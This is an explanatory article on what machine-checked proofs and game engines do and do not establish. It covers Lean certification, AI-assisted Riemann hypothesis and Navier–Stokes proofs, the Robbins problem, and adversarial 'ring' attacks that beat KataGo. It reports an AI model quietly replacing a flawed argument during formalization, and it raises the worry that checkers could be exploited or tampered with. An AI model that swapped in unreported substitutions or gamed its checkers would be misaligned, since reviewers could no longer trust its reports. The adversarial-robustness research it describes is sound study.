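# Recovering human understanding from machine proofs and strategies after they have been checked

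## What it means to check a result before understanding it

A machine proof is a mathematical proof whose steps a computer program found, whether or not any person can follow them. Programs have produced such proofs since the 1950s, and over the past year large AI models have produced many more, including claimed solutions to some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A similar change came earlier in chess and Go, where superhuman engines, programs that reliably beat the best human players, pick winning moves without any explanation. In both fields, people can now find out that a result is good well before anyone can say why, and someone then has to recover the ideas. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, wrote in November 2026 that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things", as Hindustan Times reported.

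### When the only check was a reader

For most of the history of mathematics, nobody could check a proof without following it. A written proof leaves out routine steps and assumes background knowledge, so the reader has to rebuild the argument and fill the gaps herself. If she reaches the end without an objection, she believes the theorem and also knows how the argument works. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Mathematical Proof Is a Social Compact*, Andrew Granville, a number theorist at the University of Montreal, says that the main point of a proof is to persuade its reader, and that the best verification mathematicians have is many people looking at it from different perspectives.

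The weakness of this arrangement is that nobody can check a proof that nobody can follow. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki claimed to have proved the abc conjecture, a major open question about how addition and multiplication interact. His argument ran to more than 500 pages of new definitions and notation, and almost no mathematicians could make sense of it. Years later two mathematicians translated large parts of it into familiar terms and pointed to a gap that one of them called unfixable. Mochizuki replied that they had failed to understand his work, and no independent authority could settle the dispute.

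*The Wandering Must Continue* (2026), an essay in defence of human mathematicians, uses the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 to separate verifying from understanding. Anyone can add the numbers one at a time and confirm that the total is 5050 without learning why. Writing the numbers forwards in one row and backwards in the row beneath shows the reason. Each of the hundred columns adds up to 101, so the two rows together make 10,100, and half of that is 5050. The pairing also gives the total for any other stopping point *n*, which is *n*(*n* + 1)/2, and the long addition does not. Software can now confirm whole proofs in the way that a calculator confirms the sum.

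### Formal proofs, kernels and certificates

A formal proof is written in a strict language that lets software check every step. Granville (2023), in *Accepted proofs*, quotes a definition by the mathematician Thomas Hales, in which every inference goes all the way back to the axioms, no intermediate step is missing, and nothing rests on intuition. A proof checker is a program that accepts or rejects a formal proof. Most recent formal proofs use Lean, a programming language and proof checker that its creator, Leonardo de Moura (2025), dates to 2013. Lean's users share Mathlib, a large library of definitions and proved theorems that new proofs can build on.

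A schoolroom trick shows how this works. To square a number that ends in 5, take the part before the 5, multiply it by the next whole number, and write 25 after the answer. For 35 that means 3 × 4 = 12, so the square is 1225. A pupil can use this for years with no idea why it works. In Lean, with Mathlib loaded, the claim that it always works takes one line:

`theorem ends_in_five (a : ℕ) : (10*a + 5)^2 = 100*(a*(a + 1)) + 25 := by ring`

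Everything before the `:=` is the statement that the rule holds for every whole number *a*. The word `ring` starts a tactic, a small program that looks for a formal proof, in this case by multiplying out both sides and comparing them. The result goes to the kernel, the small trusted core of the proof checker. A statement in Lean works like a data type in a programming language, and a proof works like a piece of data of that type. The kernel therefore only has to confirm that the data fits the type, wherever the data came from. The pupil who enters this line gets a certified theorem but understands the trick no better than before.

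Since only the kernel has to be right, the search for a proof can be messy. An AI model may try thousands of flawed arguments, and Lean will reject any that contain a step that does not follow. The kernel itself could have a bug, however. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers usually guard against this by writing versions of the kernel in several languages, because a mistake in one is unlikely to turn up in another.

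Asterisk's *Automating Math* points out that a program that can verify proofs cannot necessarily write them. "Formal" and "machine" therefore describe different things about a proof. A person can write a formal proof by hand, and a machine can write a proof in ordinary mathematical prose.

A formal proof is one kind of certificate, an object that lets anyone confirm a result mechanically without understanding how it was found. Certificates can be much smaller than a formal proof. Granville gives the example of factoring. Nobody knows a fast general method for finding the factors of a large number, but anyone can check proposed factors by multiplying them. For instance, finding the factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes a minute.

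In July 2026 a more consequential certificate appeared, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with the AI model Fable. The conjecture is, roughly, that if a polynomial map is reversible near every point, then another polynomial map reverses it everywhere. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) reports that a brief calculation confirms the counterexample, but that the mathematician Terence Tao thought it looked like a "massive miracle" in this form and wrote out a "digestion" of it for himself.

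### What an engine gives its user

A modern chess or Go engine of the AlphaZero type has two parts. One is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, or weights. For any position the network returns a probability for each legal move, which amounts to a first guess at what to play, and a single number *v* between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). The other part is tree search, the engine's look-ahead. The search runs down through possible continuations hundreds or thousands of times, and at each fork it takes the move with the largest value of

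*Q* + *c* · *P* · √*N* / (1 + *n*)

Here *Q* is the average *v* that the search has found beyond that move, *P* is the network's first guess for the move, *n* is the number of times the search has tried it, *N* is the number of times the search has passed through the position, and *c* is a constant. The *Q* term steers the search towards moves that have turned out well, and the rest of the formula steers it towards promising moves that it has rarely tried. When the search stops, the engine plays the move it has tried most often.

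The weights come from self-play, in which the program learns by playing against itself. After each batch of games, training adjusts the weights to bring the network's first guess closer to the search's result and *v* closer to the game's actual outcome. AlphaZero, from the London laboratory DeepMind, learned this way without any human games. Its predecessor AlphaGo started from human games and then improved by self-play.

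A chess engine gives the user a recommended move and an estimated chance of winning, such as bishop to d3 and 61 percent, usually with the continuation it predicts. Older engines scored positions by rules that people had written, such as adding points for an extra pawn or a safe king, so a patient user could trace why one position scored higher than another. But a neural network computes the score from weights that nobody has labelled.

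The guarantee is also weaker than in mathematics. The rules of chess determine who won a finished game, but they don't show whether the 23rd move was the best one available. The evidence for that is mostly that the engine keeps winning. Endgame tables are an exception because they are computed databases of the exact best result for every position with few pieces, so the answer for those positions can be looked up.

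In a speculative paper about tacit knowledge and computer memory, Chuma and colleagues trace a single line of systems from AlphaGo to AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for writing Lean proofs. In each, a learned network proposes candidates and an exact test decides which to accept. They argue that the test covers only the end product, while whatever guided the search stays in the network's weights. One can accept this without the rest of their theory, and it partly explains why a reader may learn as little from a proof that Lean has accepted as from a game engine's move.

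### Five tests of understanding

"Nobody understands it" can mean several things. Five tests, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest, make the complaint more precise, and the squaring trick is small enough to illustrate all of them.

1. Following each step. Multiply out: (10*a* + 5)² = 100*a*² + 50*a* + 50*a* + 25 = 100*a*(*a* + 1) + 25. Anyone who agrees with both equals signs passes. It is a low bar, because, as Granville notes, a reader can be convinced by every line and still not perceive the whole. Even the author of a proof can be in this position. In 1877 Georg Cantor, having matched the points of a plane one to one with the points of space, wrote to a colleague, "I see it, but I don't believe it".

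2. Stating the main idea. In the squaring trick, two fives make a ten, so the two leftover products of 50*a* fill exactly *a* more hundreds, and that is why 3 × 3 becomes 3 × 4. Granville borrows a contrast from the philosopher Ian Hacking between a proof that a person can check mechanically, line by line, and one that a person can, after some study, get into her mind as a whole. He adds that people who check proofs are most satisfied when they can reproduce the argument in their own words.

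3. Predicting what the machine would do in a new case. Suppose that the trick came from a program that hunts for arithmetic shortcuts, and someone now gives the program 43 × 47. A person who has the idea expects the same shortcut, because 3 and 7 also make ten: 4 × 5 = 20, 3 × 7 = 21, so 2021. She expects the shortcut to fail for 43 × 46. With an engine, the test is to name its move in an unfamiliar position. With a proof, it might be to say which step would break if one of the assumptions went.

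4. Using the idea on a new problem. Take 34 × 74, where the tens digits make ten and the units digits match. The leftover products are 30 × 4 and 4 × 70, which add up to 400, so once again they fill whole hundreds. That gives 3 × 7 + 4 = 25 hundreds, plus 4 × 4 = 16, so 2516. The original rule says nothing about such a product. Research mathematicians read proofs largely for this: Granville's reader wants to take the ideas away and put them to work in her own research.

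5. Teaching it to someone else, so that the learner can pass the other tests. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, turns a version of this into a rule for publishing. If the authors cannot show that they are able to give a clear, expert-level talk on their result, he argues, they should not publish it, and a proof that no human can properly explain is incomplete even after formal verification.

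The order is only approximate. A strong Go player may predict an engine's move correctly without being able to state the reason for it, much as people recognize a familiar face without being able to say how. The tests also differ in how easy they are to fake. Anybody can recite a main idea from a summary that an AI model wrote. Prediction and use are harder to fake because the answer can be checked independently, against the move the engine plays or the fact that 34 × 74 is 2516. Teaching falls somewhere in between, and much of the difficulty in faking it comes from the questions after a talk. Chuma and colleagues report Tao's complaint that people who got a result by prompting an AI model often cannot answer questions about it.

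The tests apply to one person at a time, but a field as a whole can understand a result less well than its best-informed member does. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) raises the question of what it would mean for a community to know a result that none of its members has read. The Erdős problems site, which collects open questions posed by Paul Erdős, already holds dozens of AI-generated proof submissions. Tao notes that for a substantial number of them, no expert has yet volunteered to check and vouch for the argument. Some of the submitters have said that they are not qualified to do so either.

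His remedy starts with a list of what mathematicians want from a solved problem. A proof has to exist and be correct, and someone has to communicate it clearly. Other mathematicians then have to digest and accept it, and finally fit the result into the standard theory, replacing its first proof with what he calls its right proof. Proof checkers speed up verification. The last stage is the slowest and, in his view, the most valuable.

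### The cases

People have tried to recover the ideas behind several machine results, under quite different conditions. In 1996 EQP, a theorem-proving program that William McCune wrote at Argonne National Laboratory, settled the Robbins problem, a question from the 1930s about whether three short equations suffice to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false. In autumn 2026 two separate AI-assisted proofs claimed that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. One came from OpenAI and the other from Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) gives the length of OpenAI's manuscript as 166 pages. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)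 reports that on November 20, 2026, Alpöge also released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude, and that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later. In chess, researchers searched AlphaZero's network for ideas that human players lacked and tried to teach them to grandmasters. In Go, after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, professional players began to study with engines that could show them better moves but not explain why they were better.

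## What a check does and does not establish

Explaining a result can take months, so it makes sense to check first whether the result is right and exactly which claim the evidence covers. A formal proof lets people settle both questions almost completely. A readable paper accompanied by a formal proof gives less assurance than it appears to, and an engine's move in chess or Go usually has no certificate.

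### Four criteria for a formal proof

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a good example of a proof that was checked thoroughly. On November 20 Alpöge posted a four-page note and a Lean archive of about 17 million lines, but no paper that a referee could read. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the archive contains 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, without a single comment. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The statement sets out four criteria, each of which excludes a different kind of error. The criteria come from a November 12 post on the Xena Project, Kevin Buzzard's blog about formal mathematics.

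The formal statement has to express what mathematicians intend. A proof checker cannot test this, because it has only the formal version. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a web page for people who think they have solved a famous problem, describes how easily someone can write a complicated formula, name it `TheRiemannHypothesis` and prove it, even though the formula has nothing to do with the Riemann hypothesis.

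Alpöge avoided this by proving a statement that he had not written. Mathlib already contained a definition called `RiemannHypothesis`, part of a body of work on zeta functions that Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Under this definition, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The negative even integers are the "trivial" zeros, which Riemann's conjecture leaves out. The definition excludes 1 because Mathlib assigns the zeta function an artificial value there. The function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere.

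Artificial values of this kind can change the meaning of a formal text without warning. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a small example. Let *n* be the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers, where 0 counts as natural. There is no such *n*, since every natural number equals itself plus 0, and a human reader would stop there. But Lean's operation for "the smallest member of a set" returns 0 when the set is empty. Code that defines *r* = 1/(*n* + 1) and proves that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1 therefore compiles, even though no number fits the definition of *n*.

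So people have to read the definitions. Specialists in Lean and in number theory had vetted Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis, and Maier reports that volunteers read the definitions again in November. They also combined Alpöge's proof with an older formalization and obtained Robin's inequality, a claim about the sum of a number's divisors known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. That derivation should have failed if Mathlib's definition were weaker than the real conjecture.

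A recent Meta project shows what can happen when this reading comes too late. In spring 2026 the company announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 verified declarations in about 500,000 lines. It had relied mainly on other AI models to check that the translations preserved the meaning. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who then inspected the translations. Meta claimed to have formalized 56 percent of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find a single formalized statement there without a fatal error.

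The second criterion is that the code compiles. Compiling a Lean file runs its tactics, which build the actual proofs. If the run stops with an error, something remains unproved, and if the code runs only on its author's computer, nobody else has any evidence. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's archive without errors and obtained the same export file, a raw record of the whole proof. This criterion is easy to meet, because a file that uses Lean's keyword `sorry` in place of a missing proof still compiles, with a warning.

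The theorem at the end of the code must also be the vetted statement, not something else with the same name. Lean lets users override standard definitions, even that of the natural numbers, and this could happen in many places in 17 million lines. Suppose that one file in the archive defined its own local `RiemannHypothesis` as 2 + 2 = 4. The final theorem would look right, and the kernel would correctly accept it, but only as a proof that 2 + 2 = 4.

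To rule this out, volunteers wrote a short file that states the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools, one of them Comparator, then compared that statement with Alpöge's theorem and found them identical. Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's entry in an index of Lean packages, lists its requirements as a sandbox for running untrusted code, a program that exports the finished proof and, optionally, a second kernel. Maier adds that the Mathlib files in the archive matched the official ones byte for byte.

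The last criterion is that the proof itself is valid, which the kernel checks. But the kernel checks only that the proof follows from the axioms, and a Lean user may add axioms. Someone could declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and prove it from that axiom in one line, and any kernel would accept the proof. The list of axioms therefore matters as much as the kernel's result. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who kept a public log of the verification, found that Alpöge's five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

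Lean has also had bugs, as Hindustan Times notes, so the volunteers ran several kernels written separately by different people. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof, relative to ordinary set theory, that they cannot accept a false theorem. This addresses the worry that Lean's logic itself might contain a contradiction that an AI model could stumble on and exploit. A Lean file is a program and could in principle tamper with whatever is checking it, so the kernels worked from the export file, which is plain data.

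The criteria closely match the ways amateur claims usually fail. On the Lean forum, Rute (2025) relayed a proposal to give every open problem from two collections its own file. Anyone could then paste in a claimed solution and reply that it doesn't compile, changes the theorem, or assumes extra axioms.

### What was still open two days later

Accounts differ on whether Lean's official kernel had finished checking the exported proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities listed it among the checkers that had accepted the export by November 21. Maier and the Russian news article *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) both describe its run over the full export as unfinished on November 22, although Lean had by then re-checked every file separately. The discrepancy hardly affects the verdict, since four other kernels had accepted the export. Still, Buzzard was waiting for the full Comparator run, which also hadn't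 finished. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance that "anything is fishy here is approximately zero".

The certified claim is narrower than some headlines suggest. Alpöge's archive also contains a proof of a generalized Riemann hypothesis, but only for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that govern primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. The name often refers to much larger families of functions, which the proof doesn't cover. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the original hypothesis as unsolved on November 22. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the institute's prize rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. A kernel check doesn't satisfy any of these conditions.

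### The certificate covers the code, not the paper

Alpöge published no readable proof that people could mistake for the certified version. OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes result as both a paper in ordinary mathematical language and a repository of Lean code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* explains that mathematicians thought the paper worth studying because Lean had accepted the code. In October 2026, Anders Hansen, a mathematician at Cambridge, and his co-authors Bastounis and Circelli published an objection to treating the paper itself as checked.

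To turn a written proof into Lean, an AI model usually starts with a formal statement of the theorem and the informal proof. It writes a formal proof using the informal one as a guide, runs Lean, and revises until Lean accepts the result. This loop never tests whether the formal proof still follows the informal one. If a step in the informal proof is wrong, the loop can succeed only by replacing that step.

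Researchers wrote a faulty proof that the polynomial *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factors *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and asserts that both factors are nonnegative. The factorization is wrong, since at *x* = 0 the product is −1 while *p*(0) is 1. They then asked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to write this argument in Lean. It instead returned a correct proof based on the right factorization, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean accepted that proof, which establishes that the theorem is true but not that the original argument was valid.

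Something similar, though milder, happened in the Navier–Stokes project. Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's paper is about finding a function φ whose rate of change in a certain fixed direction is a given function *F* of two variables, which repeats with period 1 in each. The lemma bounds the size of the first *m* derivatives of φ by a constant times the size of the first *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*. The corresponding Lean theorems need *m* + 5 derivatives of *F*.

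The extra derivative comes from a slightly different way of adding up a series. Both proofs break *F* into waves, one for each pair of whole numbers *k*, and the length |*k*| gives how fast the wave oscillates. Taking *m* derivatives multiplies a wave by roughly |*k*|^*m*. Going from *F* back to φ costs at most about one more factor of |*k*|. On the other side, control over the first *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* means that its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|*k*|^(*m* + 4). Altogether a wave contributes about

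|*k*|^*m* · |*k*| / |*k*|^(*m* + 4) = 1/|*k*|³

and the sum of 1/|*k*|^*p* over all pairs of whole numbers is finite whenever *p* is greater than 2. An exponent of 3 is therefore enough. The Lean proof calls on an auxiliary result that uses an exponent of 4, and it pays for this with one more derivative of *F*.

The paper's arithmetic looks sound here, and the weaker bound was evidently enough for the Lean proof. But the Lean theorem does not prove the paper's bound, because a bound that needs five extra derivatives doesn't imply one that needs four.

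A second mismatch, at equation (10.19), involves the method as well as the numbers. To show that two solutions of the same flow problem must coincide, the paper needs to bound an integral that involves the difference between their pressures. It uses a published theorem about Riesz transforms, operators that recover pressure from velocity. The Lean proof instead uses a simpler fact about the same operators together with an extra derivative, and its bound depends on a quantity absent from the paper's version. The relations given in the paper are not enough to derive the paper's bound from the Lean one. So someone who learns the uniqueness argument from the paper learns a different argument from the one checked in Lean.

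Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about both suspicions, and it located the relevant passages in about three minutes each. The questions were leading, since each named the passage and said the researchers were concerned about it. The researchers describe checking by hand as delicate and very time-consuming, and they expect more mismatches exist.

None of this shows an error in OpenAI's paper, and they don't claim there is one. According to Hindustan Times, Hansen himself thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI has replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. That is a reasonable defence of the theorem, but if there are two proofs, Lean has certified only one of them, and people are reading the other to understand the result.

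The broader claim in *Lost in Translation* gives less reason to worry about this case. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can decide, for every mathematical text, whether a faithful translation exists. The difficulty comes from texts in which a definition makes sense only if some equation has no solution in natural numbers, which no algorithm can determine in general. Comparing two particular proofs lemma by lemma is tedious but possible, and Bastounis and colleagues did some of it.

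A reader who wants to explain the Navier–Stokes proof can rely on the certificate for the final theorem, but she has to check the paper's steps as she would any other paper's. Translating the Lean code back into prose would not save her this work, because someone would have to check the translation. The same will be true of any readable account of the Riemann hypothesis proof, such as the draft that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has circulated.

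### An engine's winning chance is a forecast

Outside the endgame tables, the winning chance an engine reports depends on what its network learned in self-play. This estimate is good evidence about positions like those in training, but it can be badly wrong for unusual ones.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, set out to find such positions for KataGo, then the strongest Go engine anyone could download. They trained a second program, an adversary, on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. Ordinary self-play makes a program better at Go in general, but the adversary only had to get better at beating this one opponent. During its look-ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

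A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, while the adversary was ahead on points, and won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against a version of KataGo patched with a simple rule restricting when it may pass.

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched engine, and it found a more serious weakness. In Go, a connected group of stones comes off the board when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large group that closes into a ring around a few of the adversary's stones. It then surrounds the ring from outside and captures the whole group, which decides the game. A human player would see the danger and escape in time.

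The patched KataGo lost all 1,048 games to the adversary when it played without search. Search helps somewhat. It is measured in "visits", the number of times the look-ahead runs for each move. At 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than any human, but the adversary still won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on good home hardware, the adversary won 72 percent of 50 games. Search likely doesn't fix the weakness because it averages the network's evaluations, so if the network misjudges the ring in one position after another, the average is wrong too.

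For most of a typical loss in these games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 percent. Often that estimate collapsed only one move before the capture.

The adversary is a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it. It also does badly against other programs. Without further training, it won 6.1 percent of its games against the engine Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against another, ELF OpenGo. The idea behind it carried over much better once a person had understood it. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then played the attack himself without a computer's help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. By beating Leela Zero as well, he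 passed one of the harder tests of understanding, which is using an idea on a new problem. Other people have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo and the Chinese engine FineArt.

The attack also shows why agreement among engines is weaker evidence than agreement among proof checkers. If several separately written kernels accept a proof, that is strong evidence that the proof is valid. But Go engines learn in similar ways, and many share the same weakness, so three engines that recommend the same move may all be making the same mistake.

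### Three attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting some of its self-play games, initially 0.08 percent, from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the improved engine, and it won 47 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly altered ring attack.

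Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether more thorough defences would hold. They looked first at KataGo's later networks, which had trained on more such positions. A new adversary beat the network of May 2024, the newest they tested, in 56 percent of games at 65,536 visits. A different adversary beat the network of December 2023 in 91 percent of games at 512 visits without using a ring. It gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, which brings one of the adversary's dead groups back to life.

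Next they ran an arms race of nine rounds, in which an attacker searched for new weaknesses and KataGo trained to fix them. The final KataGo beat all the earlier attackers but still lost 42 percent of games to the last one at 65,536 visits. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train the final KataGo, won 81 percent of games against it at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096.

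Finally, Tseng and colleagues changed the type of neural network. KataGo's network processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that it might therefore judge large rings by local features. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go engine that uses a transformer, the design behind most language models, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The engine lost 78 percent of its games to an adapted ring attack at 65,536 visits. This makes self-play training a likely cause, since the engine trains only against opponents that play the way it does.

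Attacks needed more compute against the defended engines, and protecting an engine against one known attack took little compute. But each time the researchers trained a new attacker, it found another way to win, usually with a ring of a slightly different shape. Tseng and colleagues point out that a human can easily tell a novice how to defend against all of these.

Someone studying an engine's moves should treat a surprising evaluation as a hypothesis. She can play the position out against resistance, or look for features of the position that would rarely arise in self-play. She cannot get the kind of assurance that a proof kernel gives, as the last column below shows.

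| Type of output | What certifies it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Several independent kernels, a list of axioms and a comparison with a vetted statement | The vetted statement may not mean what mathematicians intend; all the checkers may share a flaw |
| Readable paper with a formal proof beside it | The formal proof, for the final theorem only | Any lemma or argument in the paper, including those that the code proves in another way |
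| Readable machine proof on its own | Nothing, until experts have read it | Any step, and the theorem |
| Small certificate, such as two factors or a counterexample | A short calculation that anyone can repeat | The calculation may settle a different question from the one people asked |
| Engine's move and winning chance | Nothing; the engine's record is only evidence | The evaluation of unusual positions, and other engines may share the error |
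| Entry in an endgame table | An exhaustive computation | A bug in the program that built the table |

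## The Robbins problem and the proof that EQP found

The proof that EQP found in 1996 fits on one page, and a patient reader can check every line by hand. People still found it hard to understand, so length alone cannot explain why a machine proof is opaque.

### Three equations about "or" and "not"

Write `x + y` for "x or y" and `n(x)` for "not x". In 1933 the mathematician E. V. Huntington showed that all the laws of Boolean algebra follow from three equations, which hold whatever *x*, *y* and *z* stand for:

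- Commutativity: `x + y = y + x`
- Associativity: `(x + y) + z = x + (y + z)`
- Huntington's equation: `n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x`

The third becomes obvious when put into words. Let *x* be "it is raining" and *y* be "it is Tuesday". Then `n(n(x) + y)` means "it is raining and it is not Tuesday", and `n(n(x) + n(y))` means "it is raining and it is Tuesday". Joining the two with "or" gives "it is raining".

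Shortly afterwards Huntington's student Herbert Robbins proposed replacing Huntington's equation with one that has four *n*'s instead of five:

- Robbins's equation: `n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x`

For example, "rain or Tuesday" and "rain or not Tuesday" are both true exactly when it is raining. On a Tuesday the second claim requires rain, and on any other day the first one does.

Any system that obeys commutativity, associativity and Robbins's equation is a Robbins algebra. Every Boolean algebra is one, since Robbins's equation is true of "or" and "not". The Robbins problem is whether every Robbins algebra is Boolean, which is equivalent to whether Huntington's equation can be derived from the other three. The difficulty is that a proof cannot rely on what we know about "or" and "not". Beeson stresses in *The Mechanization of Mathematics* that the symbols have only the properties that the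 equations give them. Even "not not x is x" must be derived before it can be used.

Robbins and Huntington found neither a proof nor a counterexample. The logician Alfred Tarski later gave the problem to many of his students and colleagues, who also failed to solve it.

### What is missing

If `n(n(x)) = x` were available, the problem would take three lines, as Bramhe and Pathak (2020), in *Automated Theorem Proving and the Robbins Conjecture*, show. Start from Robbins's equation and put `n(x)` wherever *x* occurs:

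`n(n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y))) = n(x)`

Apply *n* to both sides:

`n(n(n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)))) = n(n(x))`

Each side now starts with a double *n*. Remove both:

`n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x`

This is Huntington's equation. The first line holds in every Robbins algebra. If *H* stands for the left side of Huntington's equation, the first line is `n(H) = n(x)`, and the problem is whether one can cancel the *n* to get `H = x`.

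In a finite algebra, `n(H) = n(x)` implies `H = x`. By Robbins's equation, every element is *n* of some element, and on a finite set such an operation can't send two different elements to the same place. A Robbins algebra that is not Boolean would therefore have to be infinite, so a computer could not have found one by listing small examples.

### Winker's conditions

Steve Winker heard of the problem in 1979 from his advisor, J. Berman. McCune (1996), in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean*, recounts that Larry Wos suggested an indirect approach of looking for extra conditions that would make a Robbins algebra Boolean. One such condition is the double-negation law, and another is the existence of a zero, an element 0 with `x + 0 = x` for every *x*. Argonne's theorem provers easily showed that a zero is enough, and the argument is short enough to do by hand.

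Put 0 for *x* in Robbins's equation. Since `0 + y` is just *y*, this leaves `n(n(y) + n(n(y))) = 0`. Every element *a* is *n* of something, so this means that `n(a + n(a)) = 0` for every *a*. Now use Robbins's equation twice more:

- With *a* for *x* and `n(a)` for *y*, one of the two terms inside the outer *n* is `n(a + n(a))`, which is 0. What remains is `n(n(a + n(n(a)))) = a`.
- With `n(n(a))` for *x* and *a* for *y*, one of the terms is `n(n(n(a)) + n(a))`, which is also 0. What remains is `n(n(n(n(a)) + a)) = n(n(a))`.

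The two left sides differ only in order, so the existence of one well-behaved element implies that `n(n(a)) = a` for every `a`. Huntington's equation then follows as before.

Winker needed a much weaker condition. He proved by hand, with some insight from the provers' searches, that a Robbins algebra is Boolean if it contains a pair of elements *c* and *d* with `c + d = c`. Here *d* acts like a zero when added to *c*, but perhaps not when added to other elements. He then showed that even `n(c + d) = n(c)` is enough. This condition is weaker still, because `c + d` may differ from *c* as long as *n* maps both to the same element.

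*Robbins Algebra Lemmas* (McCune, 1996) arranges these results as a chain. The first is that a Robbins algebra is Boolean if it has an element `c` that satisfies `c + c = c`. The second, for `c + d = c`, builds on the first, and the third, for `n(c + d) = n(c)`, builds on the second.

Every Boolean algebra has a zero and so meets both of these conditions with `d = 0`. If all Robbins algebras are Boolean, then, the conditions must hold in every one of them. After Winker, it was enough to build two expressions *c* and *d*, using only `+` and *n*, and show that they satisfy `n(c + d) = n(c)`, rather than prove Huntington's equation for all *x* and *y*.

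Programs eventually proved Winker's results as well. Another Argonne page, *Robbins Algebra Lemmas*, lists EQP's times on an IBM RS/6000. EQP took 1,902 seconds (about half an hour) to prove the result on `c + d = c` and 608,688 seconds (about seven days) to prove the one on `n(c + d) = n(c)`. The second search took nearly as long as the one that settled the Robbins problem, so Winker's hand proof was a substantial part of the solution.

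### How EQP searched

EQP works only with equations and produces equational proofs, which replace equals with equals. In the *EQP 0.9 Users' Guide*, McCune (1997) recommends it for problems about lattice-like structures, a family that includes Boolean algebra, and warns that it is not really for general use. For the Robbins problem, McCune gave it Robbins's equation and the assumption that `n(c + d)` never equals `n(c)`, which denies what he wanted to prove. EQP then derived new equations until one contradicted that assumption.

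Its basic move combines two equations. EQP looks for a place inside one equation where a side of another could fit, fills in the letters so that the two match, and makes the replacement. One equation from the proof shows how this goes. Rename the letters in Robbins's equation and reorder the sums, so that it reads

`n(n(n(a) + b) + n(a + b)) = b`

Put `x + y` for *a* and `n(n(x) + y)` for *b*:

`n(n(n(x + y) + n(n(x) + y)) + n(x + y + n(n(x) + y))) = n(n(x) + y)`

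The first term inside the outer *n* is `n(n(x + y) + n(n(x) + y))`. Apart from order, this is the left side of Robbins's equation again, with *x* for *a* and *y* for *b*, so it equals *y*. Replacing it gives

`n(y + n(x + y + n(n(x) + y))) = n(n(x) + y)`

The step is easy to check but hard to think of. Its two parts, matching expressions and then shortening the result, are what EQP had to do millions of times.

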